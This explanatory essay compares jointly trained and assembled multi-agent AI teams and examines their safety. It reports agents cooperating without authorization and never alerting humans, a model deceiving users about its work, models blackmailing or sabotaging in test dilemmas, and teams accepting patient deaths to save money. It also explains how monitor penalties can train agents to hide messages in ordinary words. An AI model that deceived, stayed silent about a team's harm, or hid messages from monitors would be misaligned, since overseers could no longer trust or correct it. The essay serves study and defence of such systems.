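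Agents that learn distrust too broadly could become worse teammates. A subagent should usually take an unexpected warning from a colleague seriously, but an agent that finds the same warning on an unapproved message board should not treat it as an instruction. Training has to include both situations so that the agent learns to tell them apart, rather than becoming more or less cooperative everywhere.

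OpenAI is making these changes while also tightening security and monitoring. If unauthorized cooperation disappears in its next models, that alone will not show which cause was responsible for it in July.

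## Late 2026: what pushes developers towards each design

OpenAI kept building agent teams after the July incident, and in September it began offering outside developers the tools to run their own. Those developers choose the task, the number of agents and the tools the agents use, but OpenAI keeps the weights. A company that makes a frontier model can choose whether to train its agents together, while most of its customers can only assemble them. Pressures such as the release of a new model every few months can therefore affect makers and customers differently.

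### The limit on waiting

Brown told Patel that reasoning models do better the longer they think, but that the wait eventually becomes unacceptable. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second needs 2.8 hours to write a million tokens. Brown's rule of thumb for some tests is that four agents finish in half the time. At that rate, the user would get the answer in 1.4 hours and pay twice as much.

Running agents in parallel reduces delay, which is a strong reason to use a team, but separately trained agents can run in parallel too. Reducing delay is a reason to train agents together only if doing so makes them waste less of the extra computation.

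Agents can cooperate usefully with very little preparation. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team of k agents succeeded as often as 4k agents working independently, although even the best teams solved only about 8% of the tasks. On a shape-packing problem, a team of four Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four independent agents and 0.894 for the previous record. Anthropic may have trained Claude on some teamwork, but these particular teams did not need to be trained together.

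Communication did not always help. Park, Kontonis and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Joint training may help more in those conditions, because agents then have to judge whether a message is worth the tokens it takes to read.

### Rules that engineers write and habits that agents learn

Brown argues for learned coordination on the grounds that any preset framework brings its own constraints. According to 林, Brown compares the way OpenAI's agents cooperate without such a framework to people working together over Slack.

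Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns illustrates how much developers have to anticipate when they write a framework by hand. A verifier that is told only to check whether an answer is good will approve everything. If a router sends an event to the wrong agent, the system can fail without crashing or reporting an error. Agents that share a store of findings can get stuck in a loop, responding to each other and using tokens without making progress.

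Anthropic's remedy for such loops is a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a halt after several rounds without new findings. A fixed rule will stop some teams just before a discovery and let others run long after they should have stopped. Training that rewards the team's result and penalizes token use could teach agents to tell these cases apart. Hugging Face's number experiment used such a reward, and its agents learned to succeed more often with 37% fewer tokens. But an engineer can add a time limit in an afternoon and see the effect immediately, so learned coordination has to work much better than a fixed rule to justify a training run.

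### What it costs to train 16 agents

Suppose one update for a single agent uses eight rollouts of 50,000 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens. If 16 agents work on each rollout and each agent writes 50,000 tokens, the update needs 6.4 million tokens.

The developer could measure an agent's contribution by changing one of its actions, rerunning the whole team and comparing the results. Doing this once for each agent in each rollout takes 128 reruns of 800,000 tokens each, or 102.4 million extra tokens. Starting each rerun from the changed action would reduce this to 51.2 million, if those actions fall halfway through the rollout on average.

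The last column uses GPT-6 Astra's public price of about $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but the column leaves out the computation for the weight updates.

| One training update | Tokens | Multiple of the single-agent cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4 million | 1 | $20 |
| 16 agents, team reward only | 6.4 million | 16 | $320 |
| 16 agents, with reruns from the changed action | 57.6 million | 144 | $2,880 |
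| 16 agents, with complete reruns | 108.8 million | 272 | $5,440 |

For G rollouts, n agents, L tokens per agent and m complete reruns per agent, the total is

G · n · L · (1 + n · m)

The number of tokens needed for the reruns grows with the square of the team's size, because a larger team has more agents to test and each test involves more agents. With 32 agents, the update in the last row would need 422 million tokens.

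The 16-fold increase from the team itself may be an overestimate, since agents that divide a task each write less. Brown's rule of thumb implies that 16 agents use only a little more than four times as many tokens as one. An update would then need about 1.6 million tokens with a team reward alone, or 27.2 million with complete reruns.

However, the table is optimistic in assuming that the developer tests only one action per agent. If each agent takes 50 actions and the developer tests them all, starting each rerun from the changed action, the reruns need about 2.6 billion tokens per update. Zhang similarly notes that C3, a method that estimates the value of individual messages, needs more compute as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows.

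A single rerun is also very weak evidence when success is partly luck. Suppose the team succeeds about half the time and changing an action lowers that rate by 10 percentage points. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 5 points takes about 200 pairs of runs. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) derives how this noise depends on the number of reruns for each decision, and checks estimates that take less compute against 16 fresh continuations, which still leave a standard error of 12.5 points on a success rate of 50%.

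*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed by using the same random numbers in the original run and the altered one, so that a difference in the result is more likely to come from the changed action. If the two results have a correlation of 0.8, 40 pairs of runs are enough instead of 200. The method requires tools that always return the same response or whose responses the developer has saved, which rules out live web searches. In a large team, the software would also have to reproduce the order in which messages arrive.

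*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent's contribution and leaves the other agents unchanged. In its two-agent version, a thinker advises a solver, so the comparison needs only one extra answer, which the solver writes without the advice. If both agents write the same amount, this adds 50% to the amount of text generated. With 16 agents, the method saves much less compared with rerunning the whole team, because 15 agents still have to run.

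A thousand updates with complete reruns would take about 109 billion tokens, slightly less than OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem. A thousand updates with only the team reward would take 6.4 billion tokens and cost $320,000 at public prices. OpenAI can afford either, but most of its customers would struggle to justify even the second for a single workflow.

The engineering has become easier. ModelScope, an open platform for AI models, describes training agents to play the party game Werewolves in 70 lines of code. The werewolves and one villager with special powers shared a trainable model of 7 billion parameters, while a frozen model of 235 billion parameters played the other villagers. Zhang also describes Agent Lightning, software from Microsoft Research that can connect a training program to any existing harness. This software saves programmers' time, but the agents still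 have to generate the tokens.

### Partners that become obsolete

Moonshot released four versions of its model between January and October 2026. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before release, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. The announcement came the day before OpenAI launched its Dots agents, which ran on the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

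Training two models closely together can make it harder to replace one of them. In the example from the first section, the jointly trained planner writes short briefs, the worker fills the gaps, and the team succeeds 90% of the time. If the worker is replaced by a newer one that reads briefs literally, the success rate drops to 30%. A planner that had learned to write long briefs would succeed 80% of the time with the new worker.

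A lab that trains copies of one model to work together mostly avoids this problem, because a new version replaces every copy at once. The lab must repeat this training for each version, but it has to repeat the rest of its reinforcement learning anyway. Frequent releases are harder on a customer that trains its own small model to work with someone else's large one. Retraining with a team reward alone would cost about $1.3 million a year, assuming four releases a year, a thousand updates per release and the token counts above.

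Assembled teams also become outdated. OpenAI says that taking advantage of a new model often means reworking the harness, and it offers to do that work for its customers.

### Building a team from OpenAI's agents

Most companies that build agents don't train them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and found that they achieve reliability through the design of the whole system rather than new algorithms. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites the same survey as finding that 70% of agents in production rely on prompting existing models instead of changing weights, and that 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The survey covers agents in general, not only teams, and it predates the products of 2026. Easier training software may have lowered the 70% figure, though the new hosted products give companies another reason not to train.

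OpenAI's Agents API, which entered public beta on 10 September, is one of those products. A developer names a model, lists the tools, switches on multi-agent support and sets a maximum number of subagents. OpenAI runs the harness, which also powers Codex, and charges only for the tokens and tools the agents use. The customer decides what the team is for, but the agents in OpenAI's example all run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI probably trained to cooperate. Such a team is assembled, though its members may have learned teamwork in other teams.

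Ciridae, one of OpenAI's customers, reported that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and that subagents cut delays by a factor of four. Ciridae replaced its harness and the way it organized its agents when it moved to the API, so readers can't tell from its figures how much the model's training contributed. OpenAI says millions of people use Codex and ChatGPT for Work, but it has not said how many developers run subagents through the API.

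Dots extend the idea to people who don't write software. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement, each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns from its user's feedback. A personal dot can hand programming tasks to Codex, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also announces specialist dots for organizations. Bonifacic's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026) reported that users would soon be able to control several dots. Dots were available only to paying users at launch, so in late 2026 teams of them are still mostly planned.

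Products like these also make it less attractive to combine models from different companies. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a harness designed specifically for OpenAI's models. A developer can still build a mixed team, but may get less benefit from the harness.

### Connecting agents from different makers

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is the best-known attempt to connect agents whose makers have never worked together. Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains that each agent publishes a card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a task. If the receiving agent needs more information, the task pauses until the sender replies, whereas OpenAI's message tool does not force a pause.

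In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes Buzz, an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built to pass questions to specialist agents. About twenty of these agents run inside one service and need no protocol, but a few had to be separate. One held production credentials that Buzz should not have, and another had to be updated whenever the company's data model changed, on a different schedule from Buzz. Eon also wanted customers to be able to add their own agents. It would never see those agents' source code, so it could not have trained Buzz with them.

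Replacing an agent behind such a boundary is easier than auditing it. A customer can add an agent to Buzz by pasting in an address and login details, but the client receives only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. Eon had to write its own extension so that answers would include enough information about their origins for a second person to check them. A2A also had no proper place to record who was asking a question. Eon's workaround requires control of both ends of the connection, which Eon does not have with a stranger's agent.

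Standards change too. Version 1.0 of A2A appeared in March 2026, but Eon was still using version 0.3 in August. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the new version changed the format of the messages, including the names of a task's states, so developers had to update every program that read them.

Claims about A2A's popularity vary widely. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organizations, production use in supply chains and finance, and built-in support in the Google, Amazon and Microsoft clouds. Rijo, who writes for an advertising news site, reports that five of 22 AI firms use it. Both can be right, because an organization can support a standard without sending much work through it. Twenty-two firms are too few for a general estimate. A2A has clearly moved beyond demonstrations, but there is no good evidence yet that most agent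 teams use it.

### Learning to work with strangers

A developer can train a model for teamwork in general and then put it in teams it has never trained in. The Agents API already fits this description fairly well, if OpenAI does train its models jointly. The approach depends on how well teamwork habits carry over to unfamiliar partners, which researchers were studying long before language-model agents existed.

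In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must adapt to teammates it has not met. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken, and Stone and colleagues formally defined the problem in 2010. Suppose the planner in the first section meets a new worker that is equally likely to fill gaps in a brief or to read it literally. The team succeeds 60% of the time if the planner always writes short briefs and 65% if it always writes long ones. If the planner can find out which kind of worker it has and choose accordingly, the team succeeds 85% of the time.

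*ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) used a language model to classify a partner's type in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together. The model read a short record of the partner's behavior and compared it with earlier examples. This improved adaptation across different kitchen layouts.

Zero-shot coordination is stricter, because agents developed independently must work together without practicing first. In an example adapted from a standard problem in the field, two agents must each choose one of ten folders, and they succeed only if they choose the same one. Nine folders are identical and earn the team 1 point, while the tenth is slower and earns 0.9. Agents trained together can settle on any of the nine and score 1. But if two teams train separately and each settles on one of the nine at random, a pair with one agent from each team will match only one time in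 nine. Separately trained agents do better by choosing the slower folder, because it is the only one that stands out.

A model trained only with copies of itself can develop this sort of private convention. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) cites earlier work on one remedy, population-based training, in which the agent practices with many different partners so that it can't rely on one partner's habits. Sakana AI did something similar on a small scale when it varied the workers available to its trained coordinator.

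Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that frontier agents fail to make effective use of language clues that should help them coordinate, such as a folder named "shared" as an obvious meeting place. Even in very simple tasks, the agents struggled because they often misunderstood the coordination problem and reasoned poorly about what their partners believed. Park, Kontonis and colleagues' agents cooperated much better, but each team ran on a single model and its agents could exchange information as they worked. So far, the evidence for general teamwork is much stronger for copies of one model than for agents from different companies.

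Unfamiliar partners may also have different goals, unlike the agents in OpenAI's cooperative training. Two dots that work for different people might need to agree on a meeting time while keeping their users' salaries or negotiating limits private. Practice in teams that share a single reward would not prepare them for this, so general training would need to include partners they should trust only to a limited extent.

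### What researchers have predicted

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that training would replace prompts that prescribe the roles and number of subagents. That now looks right for OpenAI's own models but premature for the wider industry. Brown's prediction that scale would make hand-built scaffolds unnecessary also looks partly right. New models make old harnesses obsolete, but OpenAI has responded by maintaining a harness as a product.

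Walden Yan predicted that assembled teams would become practical as single agents improved. His forecast has held up well, although Cognition now also plans to train models to consult one another.

Such forecasts need wide margins of error. Brown, who works on these systems, had thought that Millennium Prize problems would still be too hard for AI in 2028, according to 林. He does not expect progress to speed up a hundredfold overnight, because experiments take time and processors, and some must wait for others to finish. The same limits apply to training teams, so they favor general training that a lab does once per model over separate training for every customer's team.

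For the next few years, labs will therefore most likely train their own models to cooperate, and customers will assemble those models into teams. The obstacle to joint training across companies is more commercial than mathematical. Each company could compute the updates for its own model from a shared reward, as Hong and colleagues' two groups of servers did, but competitors would have to run their models together throughout training. Joint training could spread much further if a lab began letting customers train its agents, at a low price, on the results of the customers' own teams.

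## What gradient training can promise when the thing that acts is a team

Companies that assemble teams from a lab's models also rely on the lab's safety training. In the 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a general reason to trust such training. They argued that developers can shape a model far more directly than parents can shape a child, because developers can read and adjust every weight, and they put the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct at about 1%. But their argument concerns a system that developers train as a whole, and most agent teams are not trained that way.

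### Why AI might be easy to control

Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments. Belrose and Pope call this "poking and prodding at the human brain's learning algorithms from the outside" in an essay quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Most people still turn out reasonably kind. Belrose and Pope expect developers to do better with AI, because gradient descent calculates which changes inside a model will produce the behavior they want.

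Their case rests on several premises:

- Developers can inspect and change everything inside a model, and they control everything it perceives.
- Gradient descent acts on whatever produces the behavior. If part of a network holds a secret plan, that part could be doing something more useful for the score, so training tends to dismantle the plan.
- Developers can reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like, so the model can't adapt to their tests.
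- Each generation of controllable AIs can help to control the next.

A common reply is that people can have a model's weights without understanding them. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* accepts that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but argues that this hope is undermined by slow progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. Byrnes writes that it might take decades to explain why a model answered "apple" instead of "banana". Interpretability researchers have since lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team has also shifted towards work that could help safety within 18 months.

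This reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because gradient descent works even if nobody understands the weights, as long as the score reflects what the developer wants. Understanding the weights would help the developer find out whether training had produced good behavior or only behavior that scores well.

Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, argues that evolution also had "white-box" access to human beings, in the sense that it could alter any part of our design. Evolution favored people who passed on their genes, yet people pursue many other aims. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had already challenged a related argument in a prize-winning essay on the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly grows more capable and departs from human values. One weakness of the comparison with training is that evolution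 never calculated how each connection in a brain affected survival. It produced variations and kept the ones that reproduced, which is more like trying out prompts than like gradient descent.

Byrnes also objects that the essay assumes future AI will be trained much like today's language models. A system that kept learning as it worked would be slightly different after every test, so earlier tests would be less informative. Belrose replied that the argument covers any AI that developers align by optimizing its internals directly, rather than with prompts or rewards and punishments.

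That reply exposes a premise that matters for teams, namely that developers optimize the same system that acts. A developer may be able to read every weight in a team of ten agents but never have calculated how those weights affect what the ten do together. Experiments on teams are also harder to reset. The agents in the July incident learned new rules from one another's messages, so resetting one agent's memory would have left those messages in place for it to read again.

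### Two safe answers that reveal a secret

A team can fail even when every member passes its own safety test, as in this invented example. A company's agents answer questions about pay, and they must never publish a total that covers fewer than ten people. One agent publishes a total of $960,000 for the 12 people in an office. Another publishes a total of $750,000 for the same office without its manager, which covers 11 people. Both agents have followed the rule, but anyone who subtracts one total from the other learns that the manager earns $210,000.

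Training each agent further on its own safety test would not help, because every attempt already earns full marks.

Now suppose that each total is worth 0.5 to the user, and that a leak costs 2 if the grader notices it, which happens with probability d. If the agents publish their totals with probabilities p and q, the team objective is

J(p, q) = 0.5p + 0.5q − 2d·pq

and the derivative for the first agent is ∂J/∂p = 0.5 − 2dq.

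In an assembled team, nobody calculates this derivative. Safety depends on whether the agents apply what they learned about privacy in separate training to their work as a team. One agent might, for instance, ask what the others have already published. Safety also depends on whether someone tests the whole team, notices the leak and rewrites the prompts.

With one-sided training, the orchestrator can learn not to request both totals, or to send both requests to the same agent, which might then notice the problem. The workers don't change, so they will still publish any total that satisfies their rule, even if the request didn't come from the trained orchestrator. This matters more when the workers take most of the steps, as in Moonshot's swarm, where the earlier estimate put their share at about 98.5%.

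Joint training can change the workers too, so they could learn to check with each other before publishing. Whether they do depends on the grader. If it compares the two totals and catches 80% of leaks, publishing both earns an average reward of −0.6, while publishing only one earns 0.5, so training discourages the leak. If the grader reads each answer separately and catches only 10% of leaks, publishing both earns an average of 0.8, and training reinforces the leak. With these rewards, training discourages the leak only if the grader catches more than 25% of leaks.

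Belrose and Pope's argument therefore applies best to jointly trained teams, because the developer adjusts the weights according to what the team does. But this also makes a bad measure of safety more harmful. If the grader misses most leaks, for example, training can teach the agents to cause them.

### Teams of aligned models

Experiments with assembled teams show that the safety training of individual agents often fails to carry over to the team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting projects modeled on real enforcement actions by US agencies. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had done this through discriminatory lending, for which it faced a $335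 million settlement.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On a sample of 74 consulting proposals, an AI grader gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.85 out of 1 and teams 0.42. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave 0.72 and 0.38. Single agents refused more of the projects, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap.

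Transcripts suggest why this happened. Agents with a broad role sometimes raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow task, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering them. When an agent objected or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it. In a news recommendation task, one agent that had written a more balanced algorithm still approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation.

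*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at two software tasks. One was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

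It was impossible to do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 patients raises the average cost to $1,445, while a budget of $1,000 per patient pays for treating only 14, half of those with sepsis. The agents had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money.

In the single-agent version, one agent wrote the whole program. In the team version, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not contact one another directly. The other task was to recommend 50 articles from a set in which half the articles were misinformation, and these tended to attract more views. Safety in that task meant the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

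| Model | Team's safety score on sepsis, compared with one agent | Team's safety score on news, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task, so a developer who tested it only on news would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

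These gaps show that teams choose differently from single agents, but they don't show that every team broke a clear rule. Teams that missed more sepsis cases usually saved money, which they had also been instructed to do. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the target because it reflects how one fully informed model weighs the two goals. That is a reasonable standard for testing whether alignment carries over to teams, even for readers who would weigh the goals differently.

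*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds another caveat, that such studies don't show the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. So they can't prove that perfectly aligned agents would form a misaligned team. In practice, though, developers have to work with imperfect models, and the sepsis results show that good results on individual tests may not predict good results in a team.

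### Why the teams missed more patients

The sepsis teams showed what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. Across all five models, single agents led by 24 points, but that lead shrank to 4 points after statistical adjustment for whether anyone tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix.

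This is good evidence for the explanation, but it may overstate how much of the gap the explanation accounts for. The AI model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to support each label with a quotation, but seeing the outcome could still have made it more likely to find failures to act in the bad runs. The same behaviors explained the gap less well on the news task.

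Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether they were dedicated agents, the other coders or the project manager. Telling them to look for safety problems was not enough. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't close the gap either.

The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a safety document and make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. This raised the sepsis teams' safety score by about 32 points, slightly more than they had trailed the single agent by, and it also worked in the worst runs. On news, it still left Opus 4.6's team 8 points behind a single agent. The remedy required no training, so changing an assembled team's instructions can make it much safer. But Srinivasan and colleagues found it by measuring whole teams and trying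 many arrangements, most of which failed.

A group can also behave in ways its members' individual preferences don't predict, even when its members all have the same task. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of identical models had to agree on one of two words. For the pair "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama models settled on "his", even though the four models had nearly identical preferences when tested alone.

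*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of 50 copies of one model. At each step, one copy saw the others' opinions and then gave its own. On a question about gender, groups of Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on an opinion that went against the model's usual one, but groups of Llama 3.1 8B did not. "Misalignment" here only means departing from the model's usual opinion, which may be harmless. The experiments matter for safety because they show that a group's behavior can be hard to predict even when all its members are the same.

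### How far alignment training carries over

Better training of individual models has sometimes nearly closed the gap. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 48 points to about 5 on the consulting projects and from 15 points to less than 1 on sepsis. On news it stayed at 14 points, because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. The later models in Srinivasan and colleagues' study again showed large gaps on sepsis, so a gap that closes for one model and one kind of team can reappear for others. The teams were organized differently in the two studies, so the later results don't necessarily mean that Anthropic's training got worse.

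In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. They placed single Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misbehavior, such as blackmail or sabotage, would help the model reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

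Conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked even better per token. Three million tokens of them had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A good score can therefore mean that training has fixed little beyond the behavior in the test.

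Most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, and it did not carry over well to agents that used tools. Anthropic's researchers then added descriptions of tools to the training chats, and misbehavior in the agent tests fell substantially, even though the model didn't need the tools to answer. Similarly, developers might be able to help a model behave well in a team by adding colleagues, assigned roles and shared files to ordinary safety training, without running whole teams. Repeating the sepsis task before and after such training would show whether it works.

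Gradient training also doesn't fully determine what a model learns from its examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

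These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that carefully chosen training can generalize broadly, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. The difference matters greatly for an assembled team because individual training is the only gradient-based influence on how its members behave together.

### Messages that a monitor cannot read

Joint training changes how agents communicate as well as how they act. Virani (2026) warns in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* that optimizing agents' communication can lead to steganography, in which messages are hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

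The danger comes from combining a team reward with a monitor. Suppose a team earns more by using a forbidden shortcut but loses reward whenever a monitor finds a message about it. The agents can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by discussing it in words the monitor doesn't recognize. Training reinforces the more rewarding of the options they happen to try. Such a code needs little room. If a message has 20 places where the sender can choose between two equally natural words, those choices can encode any six-digit number.

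Agents with shared weights might learn such a code especially easily, because the same update changes both sender and receiver. A frozen worker can't learn a new code during training, so a trained orchestrator could only use one that the worker already understood. An advantage of assembling a team is that no gradient rewards the agents for hiding anything from the team's monitor.

Brown described a similar problem within single models. According to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, penalizing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them, and OpenAI has seen signs that its models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These observations don't show that agents have developed a secret code, but they make it riskier to rely on reading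 what agents write.

A developer could test for hidden messages by training two teams that differ only in whether a monitor penalizes them. Another model would then paraphrase every message before delivery, which should keep the ordinary meaning but destroy a code that depends on exact words. If paraphrasing lowered the penalized team's performance much more than the other's, the penalized team had probably learned to hide information. Without such results for frontier models, it's hard to say how large the risk is.

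### One alignment problem or a thousand

Brown defended training agents to be highly cooperative. According to 许, he argued that the alternative is to train them as adversaries that deceive one another. If a thousand agents cooperate fully, aligning them becomes one problem instead of a thousand. He acknowledged that people at OpenAI still disagree about this.

The benefit of having one alignment problem instead of many depends on how the agents might fail. Suppose each training run has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model. If a thousand agents are copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none is dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them are. If they are instead trained separately and their faults are independent, about ten will be dangerous on average, and almost certainly at least one, but around 990 others could try to stop them. One alignment problem is therefore better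 if a single dangerous agent can cause a catastrophe before anyone reacts, but many are better if serious harm requires the help of many agents.

Copying one model creates most of this shared risk, even if the model never trained in a team. Cooperative training adds the risk that the copies will help one another do harm when they should object.

The July incident is the main evidence that this can happen. Outside reviewers looked at about 1,300 transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of trying, the probability of no attempts would have been about 2 in a million. So either almost none of the agents were inclined to try, or the same influence stopped them all, and in both cases having many agents added no protection in this respect.

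Brown attributes the silence to misalignment, not to the use of many agents. According to 林, he explained that informing on the others would have earned an agent no reward and made rewards harder to earn. This explanation is plausible and would also apply to agents trained alone. But it also supports the critics of cooperative training, because a reward for the team's success gives no agent a reason to report the team unless the developer adds one.

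Brown himself had described a use for adversaries in April 2025, when he gave the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* on behalf of the researcher Stephen McAleer. The talk covered training in which some agents try to deceive and others try to catch them. McAleer was concerned that very capable models could learn to appear aligned, so methods for detecting deception have to improve along with the models. This training doesn't have to make agents hostile to their teammates. A developer could train most agents to cooperate and train a separate inspector to find their mistakes. The inspector would have its own reward for finding real problems and a penalty for false alarms.

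The inspector would need to be independent enough not to share the other reviewers' blind spots. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, that rises to about 5%. Using a different model or different training could reduce the overlap. The inspector would also need the power to act, since the agent teams in Shen and colleagues' study stopped emailing the agents that objected.

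### Choosing prompts by their results

People who build assembled teams can reply that they optimize the team too, by keeping the prompts and software that work best. This can be very effective. OpenAI's changes to the harness and system prompt made its model compromise outside systems less than a hundredth as often. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, a safety document and a designated lead together brought most teams close to single-agent behavior.

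This kind of selection gets much less information from each test than gradient descent does. One batch of attempts gives gradient descent a direction in which to adjust every weight it trains, and K2.5's base model has about a trillion weights. Comparing two prompts shows only which one scored higher. A person or another model can read the transcripts and work out what to change, which is far more efficient than blind trial and error. But that reader can correct only the problems they notice, while gradient descent can pick up small regularities that nobody has described.

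Rare failures are difficult for both methods. A developer needs about 2,300 runs of each prompt to reliably distinguish one that causes harm in 1% of runs from one that causes harm in 2%. In gradient training, if harm occurs in one attempt out of 1,000, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no harmful attempt and so provide no direct evidence about how to avoid harm.

Prompts also don't change the model's underlying tendencies. They can draw only on behavior the model has already learned, and they compete with everything else in its context, including messages from other agents. In Belrose and Pope's terms, someone who relies on prompts is closer to a parent than to a developer with access to the weights. Belrose has said that even with prompts alone, developers would be better off than parents because they can run many controlled experiments. Developers of teams have this advantage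 too, but each experiment has to include the whole team and whatever its agents have written to one another.

Unlike prompts or gradients, software can also make an action impossible regardless of what the model has learned. In the salary example, a short program could block the publication of any total whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people. This would prevent the leak every time, but only if someone had foreseen that one total could be subtracted from another.
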